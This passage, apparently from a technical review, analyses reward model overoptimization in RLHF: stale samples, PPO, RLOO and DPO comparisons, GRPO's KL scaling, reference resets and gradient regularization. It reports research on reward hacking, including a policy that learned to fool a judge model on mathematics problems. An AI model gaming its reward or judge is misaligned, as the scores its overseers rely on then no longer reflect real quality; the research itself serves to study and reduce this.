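Noukhovitch and colleagues followed the 2022 design. They took human comparisons of Reddit summaries, relabelled them with a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters, and trained a proxy on the new labels. In the main experiments, the policy and the proxy were both Pythia models with 410 million parameters. Each run made 256 updates of 512 samples, or about 131,000 samples, with λ = 0.05. Gold reward was the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to human-written ones. The initial policy scored 25.4%.

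To make samples stale, the researchers generated N mini-batches of responses at once, then made one update on each. With N = 1, every update uses fresh samples. With N = 64, the policy generates new responses only four times in the whole run, and the last update of each round uses samples from a policy 63 updates old. N = 64 is the setting closest to the 2022 recipe, which probably made at least 128 updates per batch.

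The win rate was highest at N = 1, almost as high at N = 2, and much lower for very stale samples. But the runs from N = 1 to N = 64 all followed the same general curve of win rate against KL, although the runs with stale samples moved along it more slowly.

PPO's probability ratio probably helps keep runs that use stale samples on the curve. If the policy that generated the batch gave a response 10% of the time and the current policy gives it 11% of the time, the batch contains too few copies of that response, and the ratio of 1.1 weights each copy to compensate. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a version of RLOO without this ratio failed completely at N = 16, so they added the ratio and PPO's clip for their comparisons. The PPO result therefore may not hold for algorithms that use stale samples without a correction.

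The experiment provides less evidence about the decline than about the early gain. The researchers don't describe any of these PPO runs as passing a peak, and the most stale runs covered only the beginning of the curve, so a change in β could have gone unnoticed.

The horizontal axis is also not quite KL. The researchers measured the initial policy's perplexity on the trained policy's summaries, which depends on the average of −log π_init over those summaries. For complete responses,

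average of −log π_init = KL + entropy of the trained policy,

where entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are. If training makes the responses less varied, the fall in entropy can hide a rise in KL. The two-response policy from earlier is an extreme case. The initial policy gives both responses half the time, so its perplexity is 2 on any mixture of them. Training could move the policy from 50/50 to 90/10, a KL divergence of 0.37 nats, and the perplexity wouldn't change at all. Among PPO runs that differ only in the age of their samples, entropy probably changes in similar ways, so the shared curve is fairly believable. Different algorithms may reduce entropy by different amounts, which makes comparisons between them less secure.

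### PPO, RLOO and online DPO

With fresh samples, PPO did better than RLOO and online DPO. With stale samples, PPO and RLOO lost much of their gain, while online DPO kept most of its own. At N = 64, only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount.

At N = 4, online DPO had a higher win rate than PPO and RLOO at a lower estimated KL. If it had only moved faster along the same rising curve, its KL would have been higher too, so online DPO was on a better curve unless PPO and RLOO had already passed their peaks. However, the researchers report no repeated runs for this comparison, and a larger fall in entropy under online DPO would also have made its KL estimate too low.

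Why would online DPO tolerate stale samples better? Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that it helps to contrast a good response with a bad one. They tested a method that also draws two responses but only imitates the better one, and it did not hold up on stale samples. But RLOO with two responses per prompt also raises one and lowers the other, so contrast can't be the whole explanation. (The paper's main text says that RLOO drew one response per prompt, while its settings and its derivation both use two.)

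Another difference is that DPO pushes less hard on a pair once the policy has separated it. The weight on a pair is

σ(−λ × [log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected one]),

where each log-ratio compares the policy with the reference. With λ = 0.1, as in these runs, the weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.12 once the two log-ratios are 20 nats apart. RLOO keeps using the reward gap it calculated when the samples were fresh, until the clip intervenes. This may explain why old samples did less damage to online DPO, but nobody has isolated the effect.

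The effect of stale samples also depended on policy size. With online DPO and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the run at N = 64 ended close to the best combination of win rate and KL, while several of the 410-million-parameter runs ended far from it. A larger proxy didn't make training more robust to stale samples, but it let the policy reach the same win rate at a lower KL, as in the 2022 experiments.

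The researchers also trained chatbots from Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o both labelling the comparisons for the proxy and judging the results. These are the runs with fresh samples:

| Policy | Win rate against human responses | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 31.8% | 198 |
| PPO | 53.0% | 220 |
| Online DPO | 57.2% | 286 |

PPO and online DPO reached similar proxy rewards, so the four-point gap appeared only in the judge's evaluations. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the gap to PPO's instability and the difficulty of tuning it. Response length could also have contributed. In the summarization experiments of *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, unless the prompt also asked which summary was more concise.

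### Updating repeatedly on the same batch

With N = 64, samples are old but the policy trains on each one only once. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested batch reuse separately by making one, two or three updates on each mini-batch.

Extra updates on each batch raised the win rate for a given number of samples in the policies with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. But at all three model sizes, they also increased the KL needed to reach a given win rate, so batch reuse changed the curve. Stale samples alone had not changed it in PPO. This comparison is imperfect because the reuse experiment apparently trained with online DPO.

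The noise model from the previous section would produce both results. When each update uses samples that haven't been used before, even if they were generated earlier, the errors in different updates mostly cancel. When T updates use the same mini-batch, they repeat the same error T times. For equal progress, this multiplies the KL due to noise by T, just as dividing the batch size by T would. In the earlier example, a run reached a given reward at 10 nats, 2 of them due to noise. With three updates per mini-batch, noise would account for 6 nats, and the run would need 14 to reach the same reward. Fitting a straight line from the origin to that point would give an α about 15% lower.

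If the 2022 PPO runs made several passes over each batch, their coefficients may partly reflect extra KL that a single pass wouldn't add.

Selecting more extreme pairs also raised the KL at which policies reached a given win rate. Noukhovitch and colleagues drew four responses per prompt instead of two and trained online DPO on the best and the worst. This roughly doubled the reward gap within each pair, close to the increase expected for normally distributed rewards, from 1.13 to 2.06 standard deviations. Training was so much faster that they halved both the learning rate and the number of updates, and the policies reached the same win rate in little more than half the time. The extra KL shrank as the models grew but was still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

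### A frontier of proxy reward

Some comparisons between algorithms use the same reward model for training and evaluation. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) compares its new algorithm, KLQ, with PPO in this way.

KLQ trains the policy to predict rewards. It defines the value of choosing token a after text s as

Q(s, a) = λ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s),

where V(s) is a separate estimate of the reward still to come. Training adjusts Q to match the rewards that the policy's responses actually earned. The log-ratio is part of Q, so improving these predictions changes the policy as well. Brown and colleagues prove that the updates of an idealized KLQ match those of a modified PPO, one that replaces the clip with a penalty on divergence from the previous policy.

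They trained Pythia 1B on summarization and dialogue with several values of λ. The two algorithms had very similar frontiers of final reward model score against KL. The results were noisy enough that a higher KL didn't always come with a higher score, so only a large difference between the algorithms would have been visible.

The score came from the reward model used in training, so this frontier shows proxy reward, not gold reward. Brown and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to compare the two algorithms' responses, and KLQ's had the higher win rate at every λ on both tasks. If that difference is real, the algorithms produced responses of different quality at the same proxy reward and KL. But each task had only 32 prompts, which gives a single win rate near 50% a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The comparisons also used the same prompts for every λ, so the repeated wins aren't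 independent.

### The 2023 comparison of DPO with PPO

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they reported a much larger difference between algorithms, with DPO's reward–KL frontier above PPO's throughout. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier labelled the comparisons and also supplied the true reward, so it served as the gold model. The 22 runs across all methods included four target KL values for PPO (3, 6, 9 and 12 nats) and four values of λ for DPO (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5). The researchers measured reward and KL every 100 steps.

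DPO was also above the frontier of PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's score. Those runs optimized the true reward instead of a proxy, so at their optimum no other method could have had a higher true reward at the same KL. DPO's lead therefore shows that these PPO runs were well short of their optimum, even though one version had normalized rewards and extra tuning. The gap reflects how well those PPO runs optimized, and better tuning could shrink or reverse it.

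The summarization results were closer. At a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most probable token, DPO won 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to that of the model without preference training, while DPO's was much more stable. Sampling temperature is therefore another setting to hold constant, because lowering it changes the distribution of responses, and with it both gold reward and KL.

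Later researchers disputed DPO's advantage. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite 2024 studies that found DPO on a fixed dataset worse than online methods at reaching high reward, because it never trains on fresh responses from the policy. In their own summarization runs, PPO with fresh samples also beat online DPO. The ranking of algorithms has depended on tuning and on how old the samples were, so the 2023 frontier is weak evidence that DPO has a better curve in general.

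### Fits for DPO-type methods

In 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that the 2022 formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, though only about as well as a quadratic in d. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at three model sizes and seven values of λ.

The three methods train on the same pairs with different losses. Let x be λ times the difference between the two log-ratios, so x grows as the policy comes to favour the chosen response. The last two columns show the size of each loss's gradient with respect to x.

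| Method | Loss | At x = 0 | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(x) | Up, 0.5 | Up, 0.12 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | Up, 1 | None |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | Up, 2 | Down, 2 |

DPO pushes the two responses in a pair apart indefinitely, SLiC stops at x = 1, and IPO pulls the policy back if it goes past that point. In the experiments, DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same λ and was less prone to overoptimization. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

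A method that ends at a lower KL differs in where it stops, and a run that stays close to the initial policy may never reach its peak. Showing that IPO has a different curve would require comparing win rates at equal KL or publishing the fitted coefficients, α and β, for each method. Rafailov and colleagues do not give these values in the text. Each win rate also comes from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 points and modest differences between the methods would be hard to detect.

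The KL budget, which λ controls, had a clearer effect. With small λ, the win rate in most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then fell as KL kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL for the same λ and began to overoptimize almost immediately. In a separate test at 2.8 billion parameters, a length penalty did change the frontier, lowering the win rate at small KL, but it didn't prevent overoptimization.

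The decline may also have a different cause from the one in PPO. DPO never scores new responses, so training can't find ones that a separate reward model overrates. But a fixed set of pairs leaves most of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible responses, where the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, and each wins once. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy treats those two alike, whether each has a probability of 50% or each has 1% and the third response, which was never compared, has 98%. Which of these policies a run produces depends on how training proceeds, so the recipe can affect the result more than it could if every response had an explicit reward.

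*RePO* (2025) fits the same formula to another DPO-type method, again with GPT-4 win rates as gold reward. The method has no reference model and so no KL to measure, so d is instead the average gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses. The fit was still good. Its α and β have different units from those of the 2022 fits, so they can't be compared. The formula's fit on such different axes suggests that it can describe many curves that rise and then fall, whatever produces them.

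### GRPO's effective KL coefficient

A limited search found only qualitative evidence for GRPO, with no fitted values of α and β. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy for lawyerly style showed the same kind of trade-off as the 2022 PPO runs. Part of the damage came from a switch in the kind of output the model produced. A sudden switch might cause a sharper drop than the smooth 2022 formula allows.

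In the absence of fits, the algorithm's equations give some idea of what to expect. GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, s, but usually not the KL penalty, which is in the loss. With one update per batch, the update for a prompt is proportional to

average of [(rᵢ − group mean)/s] ∇log π(yᵢ|x) − λ∇KL

= (1/s) × {average of (rᵢ − group mean) ∇log π(yᵢ|x) − λs∇KL}.

The part in braces is the update without the division, but with a KL coefficient of λs. The factor 1/s outside acts on the learning rate. For λ = 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*:

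| s | KL coefficient in reward units | Learning rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 10 |

When s = 0.5, the effective penalty is half of λ. On the invented curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a penalty of 0.18 made a run settle at the peak, at d = 2.7. Halving that penalty would move the settling point to d = 5.4, raising the KL divergence from 7.4 to about 30 nats and lowering gold reward from 1.36 to 0.83.

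Doubling every proxy score also doubles s, so GRPO's advantages don't change and λ needs no adjustment. This removes one of the problems with copying λ between reward models. But s can shrink during training as the policy's responses to each prompt become more alike. The effective penalty then weakens when the policy is already far from its starting point. If a developer instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalizing, GRPO divides both by s, so the penalty doesn't weaken relative to the reward.

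If s were the same for every prompt and never changed, the division would affect only the stopping point and the speed. In practice s differs between prompts, and this can change the curve. Take two prompts with normally distributed proxy rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and suppose that training reaches its optimum with a correct KL gradient. At an average of 2 nats, the two objectives divide the KL very differently:

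| Objective | KL on the first prompt | KL on the second prompt | Average gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without division by s | 3.96 nats | 0.04 nats | 1.42 |
| With division by s | 2 nats | 2 nats | 1.10 |

The division makes the policy move as far in KL on the prompt where there is little reward to gain as on the other. If gold reward rises by 0.6 for each point of proxy reward on both prompts, α is 23% lower with the division than without it. The division could instead improve gold reward if the proxy's scores vary widely on some prompts mainly because of its errors, since the policy would then move less on those prompts.

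*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the advantage in Dr. GRPO as rᵢ minus the group mean. With one update per batch, the probability ratio is 1 and its gradient is ∇log π, so the update is REINFORCE with the group mean as the baseline. The advantages are (G − 1)/G times those of RLOO, where G is the group size. If the penalty is in the loss, λ in Dr. GRPO therefore acts like a λ that is G/(G − 1) times as large in RLOO, a difference of 33% for groups of four and under 2% for groups of 64. After adjusting λ and the learning rate, a curve fitted to one of these two algorithms should hold for the other.

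Other REINFORCE variants take more care to compare, because switching between REINFORCE++ and GRPO, for example, changes the form of the KL penalty as well as the advantages. *CPGD* (2025) describes REINFORCE++, which adds several of PPO's techniques to REINFORCE and uses a token-by-token KL penalty. GRPO instead uses the K3 estimator outside the advantage.

Group size may matter for GRPO too. *MO-GRPO* (2025) trained English-to-Japanese translation on two rewards, BLEURT for translation quality and jReadability for ease of reading. As the group grew from two to six responses, ordinary GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87, while its quality score fell from 0.67 to 0.64, below the untrained model's 0.66. Both scores were part of the training reward, so neither is a gold reward, and without KL measurements we can't tell whether the larger groups only moved the policy further. With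 the rewards on a more suitable scale, ordinary GRPO no longer traded quality for readability. Dividing by s cancels changes in the total reward's scale, but it can't correct the balance between its component rewards.

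## Do runs with equal proxy reward have equal gold reward?

Some recipes need more KL than others to reach the same gold reward, so it might be better to plot gold reward against proxy reward than against KL. Training raises proxy reward directly, and a developer can measure it without a gold model. If runs with equal proxy reward always had equal gold reward, a developer could fit gold reward against proxy reward once and reuse the fit for any recipe.

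### PPO and best-of-n in 2022

Gao and colleagues found that gold reward took far more KL to peak, and then to decline, with PPO than with best-of-n. They suggest this is because best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL grows only with log n, while each PPO update builds on the previous one, so the changes accumulate and KL grows much faster. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms.

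A small change to the policy can also inflate proxy reward more than a large one, if it favors a response that the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three responses that are equally likely under the initial policy. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy scores the second 1 and the others 0. A policy that gives the first response 70% of the time and each of the others 15% is 0.280 nats from the initial policy, and its proxy reward is 0.15 too high. A policy that gives the second response 40% of the time, with the added probability taken from the third, is only 0.013 nats away, but its proxy reward is 0.40 too high.

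PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. They had rescaled each proxy so that differences between its scores matched the gold model's confidence in its preferences, which made the units comparable between proxies.

The PPO and best-of-n curves still didn't coincide. At first, PPO needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. A developer who used the best-of-n curve to predict PPO's gold reward would therefore overestimate it early in training and underestimate its peak.

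PPO runs with different KL penalties also had different gold rewards at equal proxy reward, although they shared a curve when plotted against KL. So neither KL nor proxy reward put all the 2022 results on a single curve. In the later chatbot experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues, PPO and online DPO had different win rates at similar proxy rewards.

### How equal averages can hide a difference

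A reward model can give almost the same score to responses of very different quality. Gao and colleagues report two answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.897 and a gold score of −0.337. With n = 3,000, it chose one about a bore hole, with a proxy score of 0.900 and a gold score of 0.273. If one policy favoured the first answer and another favoured the second, they would have nearly equal proxy rewards on this prompt but quite different gold rewards.

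The spread of proxy scores also affects the average gold reward. In the earlier example of a bent relationship, responses with proxy scores z standard deviations above the initial average had an average gold reward of 0.6z − 0.1z². If all of a policy's responses have z = 3, its average gold reward is 0.9. If half have z = 1 and half have z = 5, the average proxy reward is the same but the average gold reward is 0.5.

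Wahi also describes a problem with five possible responses, small enough to solve exactly. The proxy overrates two rare, poor responses. One can optimize against it by best-of-n, by exponential reweighting (the theoretical optimum for a KL penalty), or by a restricted reweighting that depends on a single fixed feature of each response. Wahi uses the restricted method as a simple stand-in for editing a prompt. Choosing settings that give the three methods almost equal proxy reward produces these results:

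| Policy | Proxy reward | KL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.30 | 0 nats | 0.31 |
| Best-of-9 | 0.79 | 1.21 nats | 0.68 |
| Exponential reweighting | 0.79 | 1.19 nats | 0.67 |
| Restricted reweighting | 0.79 | 1.22 nats | 0.60 |

The three optimized policies nearly match in KL as well, so even the two measurements together don't determine gold reward.

How large can such differences be? Suppose a policy π has the same average proxy reward as the theoretical optimum π_λ. Then

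KL(π, π_init) = KL(π_λ, π_init) + KL(π, π_λ).

Any KL beyond what the optimum needed is therefore exactly the KL divergence between π and the optimum. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, which Wahi uses to bound changes in a proxy's error, the gold rewards of the two policies can differ by at most

W√(KL(π, π_λ)/2),

where W is the difference between the highest and lowest possible gold rewards. For a win rate, W = 1. An extra 0.1 nats allows a difference of up to 22 percentage points, and an extra 2 nats allows any difference at all. PPO can easily use that much extra KL, so matching its proxy reward to another method's guarantees very little about gold reward.

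### Resetting the reference policy

Reference resets provide a more direct test, because in theory they shouldn't change where training ends. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that as a policy moves away from its reference, the KL penalty can come to dominate the loss and make updates smaller. A reset counters this by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer's running averages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a large run that replaced the reference every 400 steps, for a total of 26 stages. The run trained R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

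Suppose that every stage reaches its optimum. The first stage multiplies each response's initial probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. The second stage does the same to the result of the first, and so on:

π₁ ∝ π_init exp(r/λ)

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/λ) ∝ π_init exp(2r/λ)

π_k ∝ π_init exp(kr/λ).

The last policy is also the optimum of a single run with a coefficient of λ/k and no resets. For example, if two responses start out equally likely, their proxy rewards differ by 1 point and λ = 1, each stage multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by 2.72. Its probability rises to 73% after one stage, 88% after two and 99.3% after five. A single run with λ = 0.2 also ends at 99.3%.

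### An experiment with matched proxy reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this prediction in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts using Dr. GRPO with one update per batch. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled about 278,000 comparisons to train the proxy.

One run had λ = 0.3 and reset its reference every 200 steps, while the other had λ = 0.06 and no resets. After 1,200 steps, proxy reward was roughly equal, as the derivation predicts, but gold reward was clearly higher in the run with resets.

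The match isn't exact, because five stages of 200 steps end at step 1,000. By step 1,200 the run with resets had completed six stages, which is equivalent to a fixed coefficient of 0.05. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Ackermann and colleagues also tuned the fixed penalty over six values from 0.03 to 0.08, including 0.05. When they plotted gold reward against KL, no fixed coefficient matched the resets. The curves themselves therefore differ, and stopping the fixed-penalty runs earlier or later wouldn't remove the difference.

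Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the initial policy as the reference and lowering the penalty to λ/i in stage i. In theory, this schedule has the same optimum as resetting the reference at every stage. It did noticeably better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets. They suggest that a reset holds the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage, while a weaker penalty towards the initial policy doesn't.

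The benefit varied between models. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to reference summaries, with λ tuned separately for training with and without resets.

| Model | Initial policy | DPO | DPO with resets | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
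| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 points for Pythia 2.8B, but did not raise it for Qwen2.5 1.5B. That model already had the highest win rate without resets, so it may have had less room to improve. The table has no error bars, and differences of one or two points could easily be noise.

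### Did both runs have the same optimum?

The derivation assumes that the penalty has the correct gradient, which may not hold here because Ackermann and colleagues put the KL estimate in the loss. If they used the K3 estimator, as is usual in GRPO, the penalty acted like the swapped KL divergence that Shah and colleagues describe. With that penalty, resets change the optimum.

In the two-response example, a single run with the swapped penalty and λ = 0.2 gives the better response 91.0% of the time. Five stages with λ = 1 give it 97.9% of the time. The single run would also reach 97.9% with a lower λ. With many possible responses, however, the two procedures can favour different ones, and there may be no fixed λ at which a single run reproduces the result of resets.

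The swapped penalty multiplies probabilities by 1/(1 − x) instead of exp(x). The two factors are nearly equal when x is small, as it is under a strong penalty. Several strongly penalized stages should therefore end closer to the theoretical path than one weakly penalized run. This could explain part of the gain from resets, though nobody appears to have tested it. Repeating the experiment with K1 in the reward would help test this, because that penalty has the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues list the settings that produce it in common software libraries.

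### Flat and sharp optima

Ackermann and colleagues have a different explanation, based on how much proxy reward falls when the policy's parameters change slightly. It falls a lot at a sharp optimum and very little at a flat one. They argue that reward hacking often means finding a sharp optimum, where the reward model gives a high score to one odd response but not to similar ones.

They argue that keeping the gradient small steers training towards flat optima, where the policy is less likely to produce pairs of similar responses with very different proxy scores. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, such pairs reflect errors by the reward model.

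For the last step, they prove a lower limit on the reward model's loss. Let P be the probability that two of the policy's responses lie within a distance δ of each other but have proxy scores more than K apart. If true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and K is greater than Lδ, then

excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P,

where σ is again the logistic function, and excess loss is the proxy's loss on comparisons between the policy's responses minus the loss of the true reward. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.013. Sharpness therefore implies some inaccuracy, but flatness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a reward model can be consistently wrong about a whole group of similar responses.

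To test the explanation, Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness during training as the largest fall in proxy reward across 32 random changes to the policy's parameters. They also had the gold model label new responses and calculated the proxy's loss on them. After each reset, the gradient grew suddenly and proxy reward rose quickly. Once proxy reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and sharpness and the proxy's loss fell with it.

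This may be why longer stages, with more steps between resets, improved gold reward at a given KL even though proxy reward had already levelled off within each stage. A developer who stopped each stage when proxy reward levelled off would miss some of this improvement. Ackermann and colleagues settled on 200 steps because 400 required too much compute.

The run with resets reached higher gold reward than the run without them even when the proxy's loss was the same. This suggests that proxy accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference in gold reward.

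### Gradient regularization

If small gradients are what help, a developer could encourage them directly. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the training objective. Ackermann and colleagues estimate its effect by calculating the gradient twice. They compute the gradient g of the loss, move the parameters by εg, and compute the gradient g′ there using the same responses. They then return to the original parameters and update them with

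g + γ(g′ − g)/ε,

where γ sets the strength of the regularization and ε is 0.001. Where the loss curves sharply, g′ differs more from g and the correction is larger. The second calculation adds little time, because generating responses takes much longer than updating the policy. In one experiment, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with regularization and 0.06 without.

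Gradient regularization has no reference policy, so it can replace the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested both methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons and judged the results. They stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, so a difference in final win rates is less likely to come from one method training too long.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
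|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, but resets no longer had a clear advantage over an ordinary KL penalty. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran the whole process three times, including the initial supervised training and the reward model training. The average win rates were 30.4% with a KL penalty, 30.6% with resets and 32.6% with gradient regularization. Each method's win rate varied by 12 to 20 points between repetitions, far more than the averages differed between methods. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, and gradient regularization did best in the other two.

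The gains were larger when a language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, was given the correct answer, but the policy could still fool it. Accuracy on the test problems served as gold reward. A policy of the same size as the judge started at 37.5%. Its accuracy fell to 1.9% without regularization, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. The researchers didn't tune λ for this task, so a better penalty might narrow the gap. In runs with a smaller policy and no regularization, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge, so developers might be able to use the gradient's size as a warning sign without a gold model.

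One result fits poorly with the idea that resets work by regularizing the gradient. In a comparison of implementation choices on Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B's best win rate with gradient regularization was 58.4%. On the same task, the tuned KL penalty had reached 62.2% and resets 78.1%. The 58.4% comes from a single seed, and the runs may have differed in length. But if resets helped mainly by keeping gradients small, regularizing the gradient directly would probably recover more of their gain.

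Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes continuous responses and a Gaussian policy, whereas text is made of discrete tokens. The proof also requires a measure of distance between responses under which true reward changes gradually, but changing one digit can make a correct answer to a mathematics problem wrong. They note that if a reward model is wrong across a broad region, gradient regularization could steer the policy into it, where a small gradient would be misleading evidence that the reward model is accurate. They saw no sign of this in their experiments.

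### Dependence on the route

The cause of the gain from resets is therefore still uncertain, but the comparison at 1,200 steps holds whatever the cause. The two runs had the same proxy, the same initial policy and about the same proxy reward, yet their gold rewards differed. How the policy was trained affected which high-scoring responses it learned to give. A curve fitted to the fixed-penalty runs would have underestimated gold reward with resets, whether plotted against KL or proxy reward.

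There is also no standard correction to apply. Resets raised the win rate by 16 points for Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries, made almost no difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same task, and lowered it by 3.6 points for Qwen2.5 3B on AlpacaFarm. A developer who adds resets would need new gold measurements for their own model and task.

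## How do recent large training runs differ from the runs behind the curves?

The experiments above mostly trained small policies on short tasks, against one learned reward model. Developers of large models now do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools, where software can often check whether an answer is right. They have also changed most of the 2022 settings. Their best-known change, removing the KL penalty, matches the 2022 recipe, because Gao and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, λ, to zero in nearly all their runs.

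### The disclosed recipes

The tables below compare the 2022 recipe with some later ones. GLM-4.5 (2025) and GLM-5 (2026) come from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and Kimi K2 (2025) comes from Moonshot AI. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a programming model from ByteDance, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, a method that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. *LEGO-RL* (2026) covers coding agents, and *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) covers a vision-language model. A dash marks a setting left out of the comparison.

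| Run | Algorithm | λ | Allowed probability ratio | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 experiments | PPO | 0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 256 | 0.004 × an unstated base |
| Seed-Coder | GRPO | 0 | Up to 1.28 | 128 | 10⁻⁶ |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning | GRPO | 0 | — | — | — |
| Kimi K2 | Squared-error objective | 0 towards the initial policy | No clip | — | — |
| GLM-5, reasoning | GRPO | 0 | 0.8 to 1.28 | 32, in groups of 32 | — |
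| SAO test runs | Policy gradient with a critic | 0 | 0.7 to 6.0 | 128 | 10⁻⁶ |
| LEGO-RL | GSPO | 0.001 | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 512 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Leum-VL | GRPO | 0 | — | 3,120 | 10⁻⁶, falling to 10⁻⁷ |

| Run | Steps | Age of samples | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 experiments | — | Probably up to 127 updates or more | One fixed reward model |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning | — | Synchronous | Mostly automatic checks |
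| Kimi K2 | — | Synchronous, but unfinished responses carry over | Automatic checks and the model's own judgements |
| Olmo 3 | — | Asynchronous | Includes rule-based checks |
| GLM-5, reasoning | — | Fresh | Pass or fail, from judge models and automatic tests |
| GLM-5, agent tasks | — | Asynchronous, with an age limit | Software, terminal and search tasks with checkable results |
| SAO test runs | About 1,000 | Asynchronous | Mathematics and coding tasks |
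| LEGO-RL | — | At most one version behind | Coding tasks |
| Leum-VL | 150 | Asynchronous, one update per batch | 13 types of task |

Some of these numbers are less comparable than they look. GSPO, the algorithm in *LEGO-RL*, clips one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. With a limit of 1.0004, the probability of a 1,000-token response can rise by a factor of 1.0004¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.5, and that of a 10,000-token response by a factor of about 55.

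Equal learning rates don't guarantee equal speed either. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, an optimizer that scales its steps differently from Adam, so the square-root rule for batch size may not apply. In GLM-5's agent training, Z.ai restarts the optimizer whenever it sends new weights to the machines that generate responses.

### Training without a reference penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for long reasoning, gives the usual argument for removing the penalty. RLHF is meant to adjust a model while keeping it close to its starting point, but a model has to move far from that point to learn to reason at length. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) adds that the penalty discouraged varied behaviour in early experiments, and that computing it requires running a second model. Z.ai removed it from GLM-5's reasoning training to make the model improve faster.

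*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann et al.) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples of models trained on rule-based rewards without a KL penalty. The previous Olmo model still used a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.1, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). But Lambert notes that in RLHF, a KL penalty towards a reference is still the most popular way to restrain the policy.

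Kimi K2 is sometimes described as keeping the penalty, but its penalty is of another kind. Moonshot took the objective from its earlier model, *Kimi k1.5* (2025). For each response, training reduces

(r − group mean − τ log(π/π_old))²,

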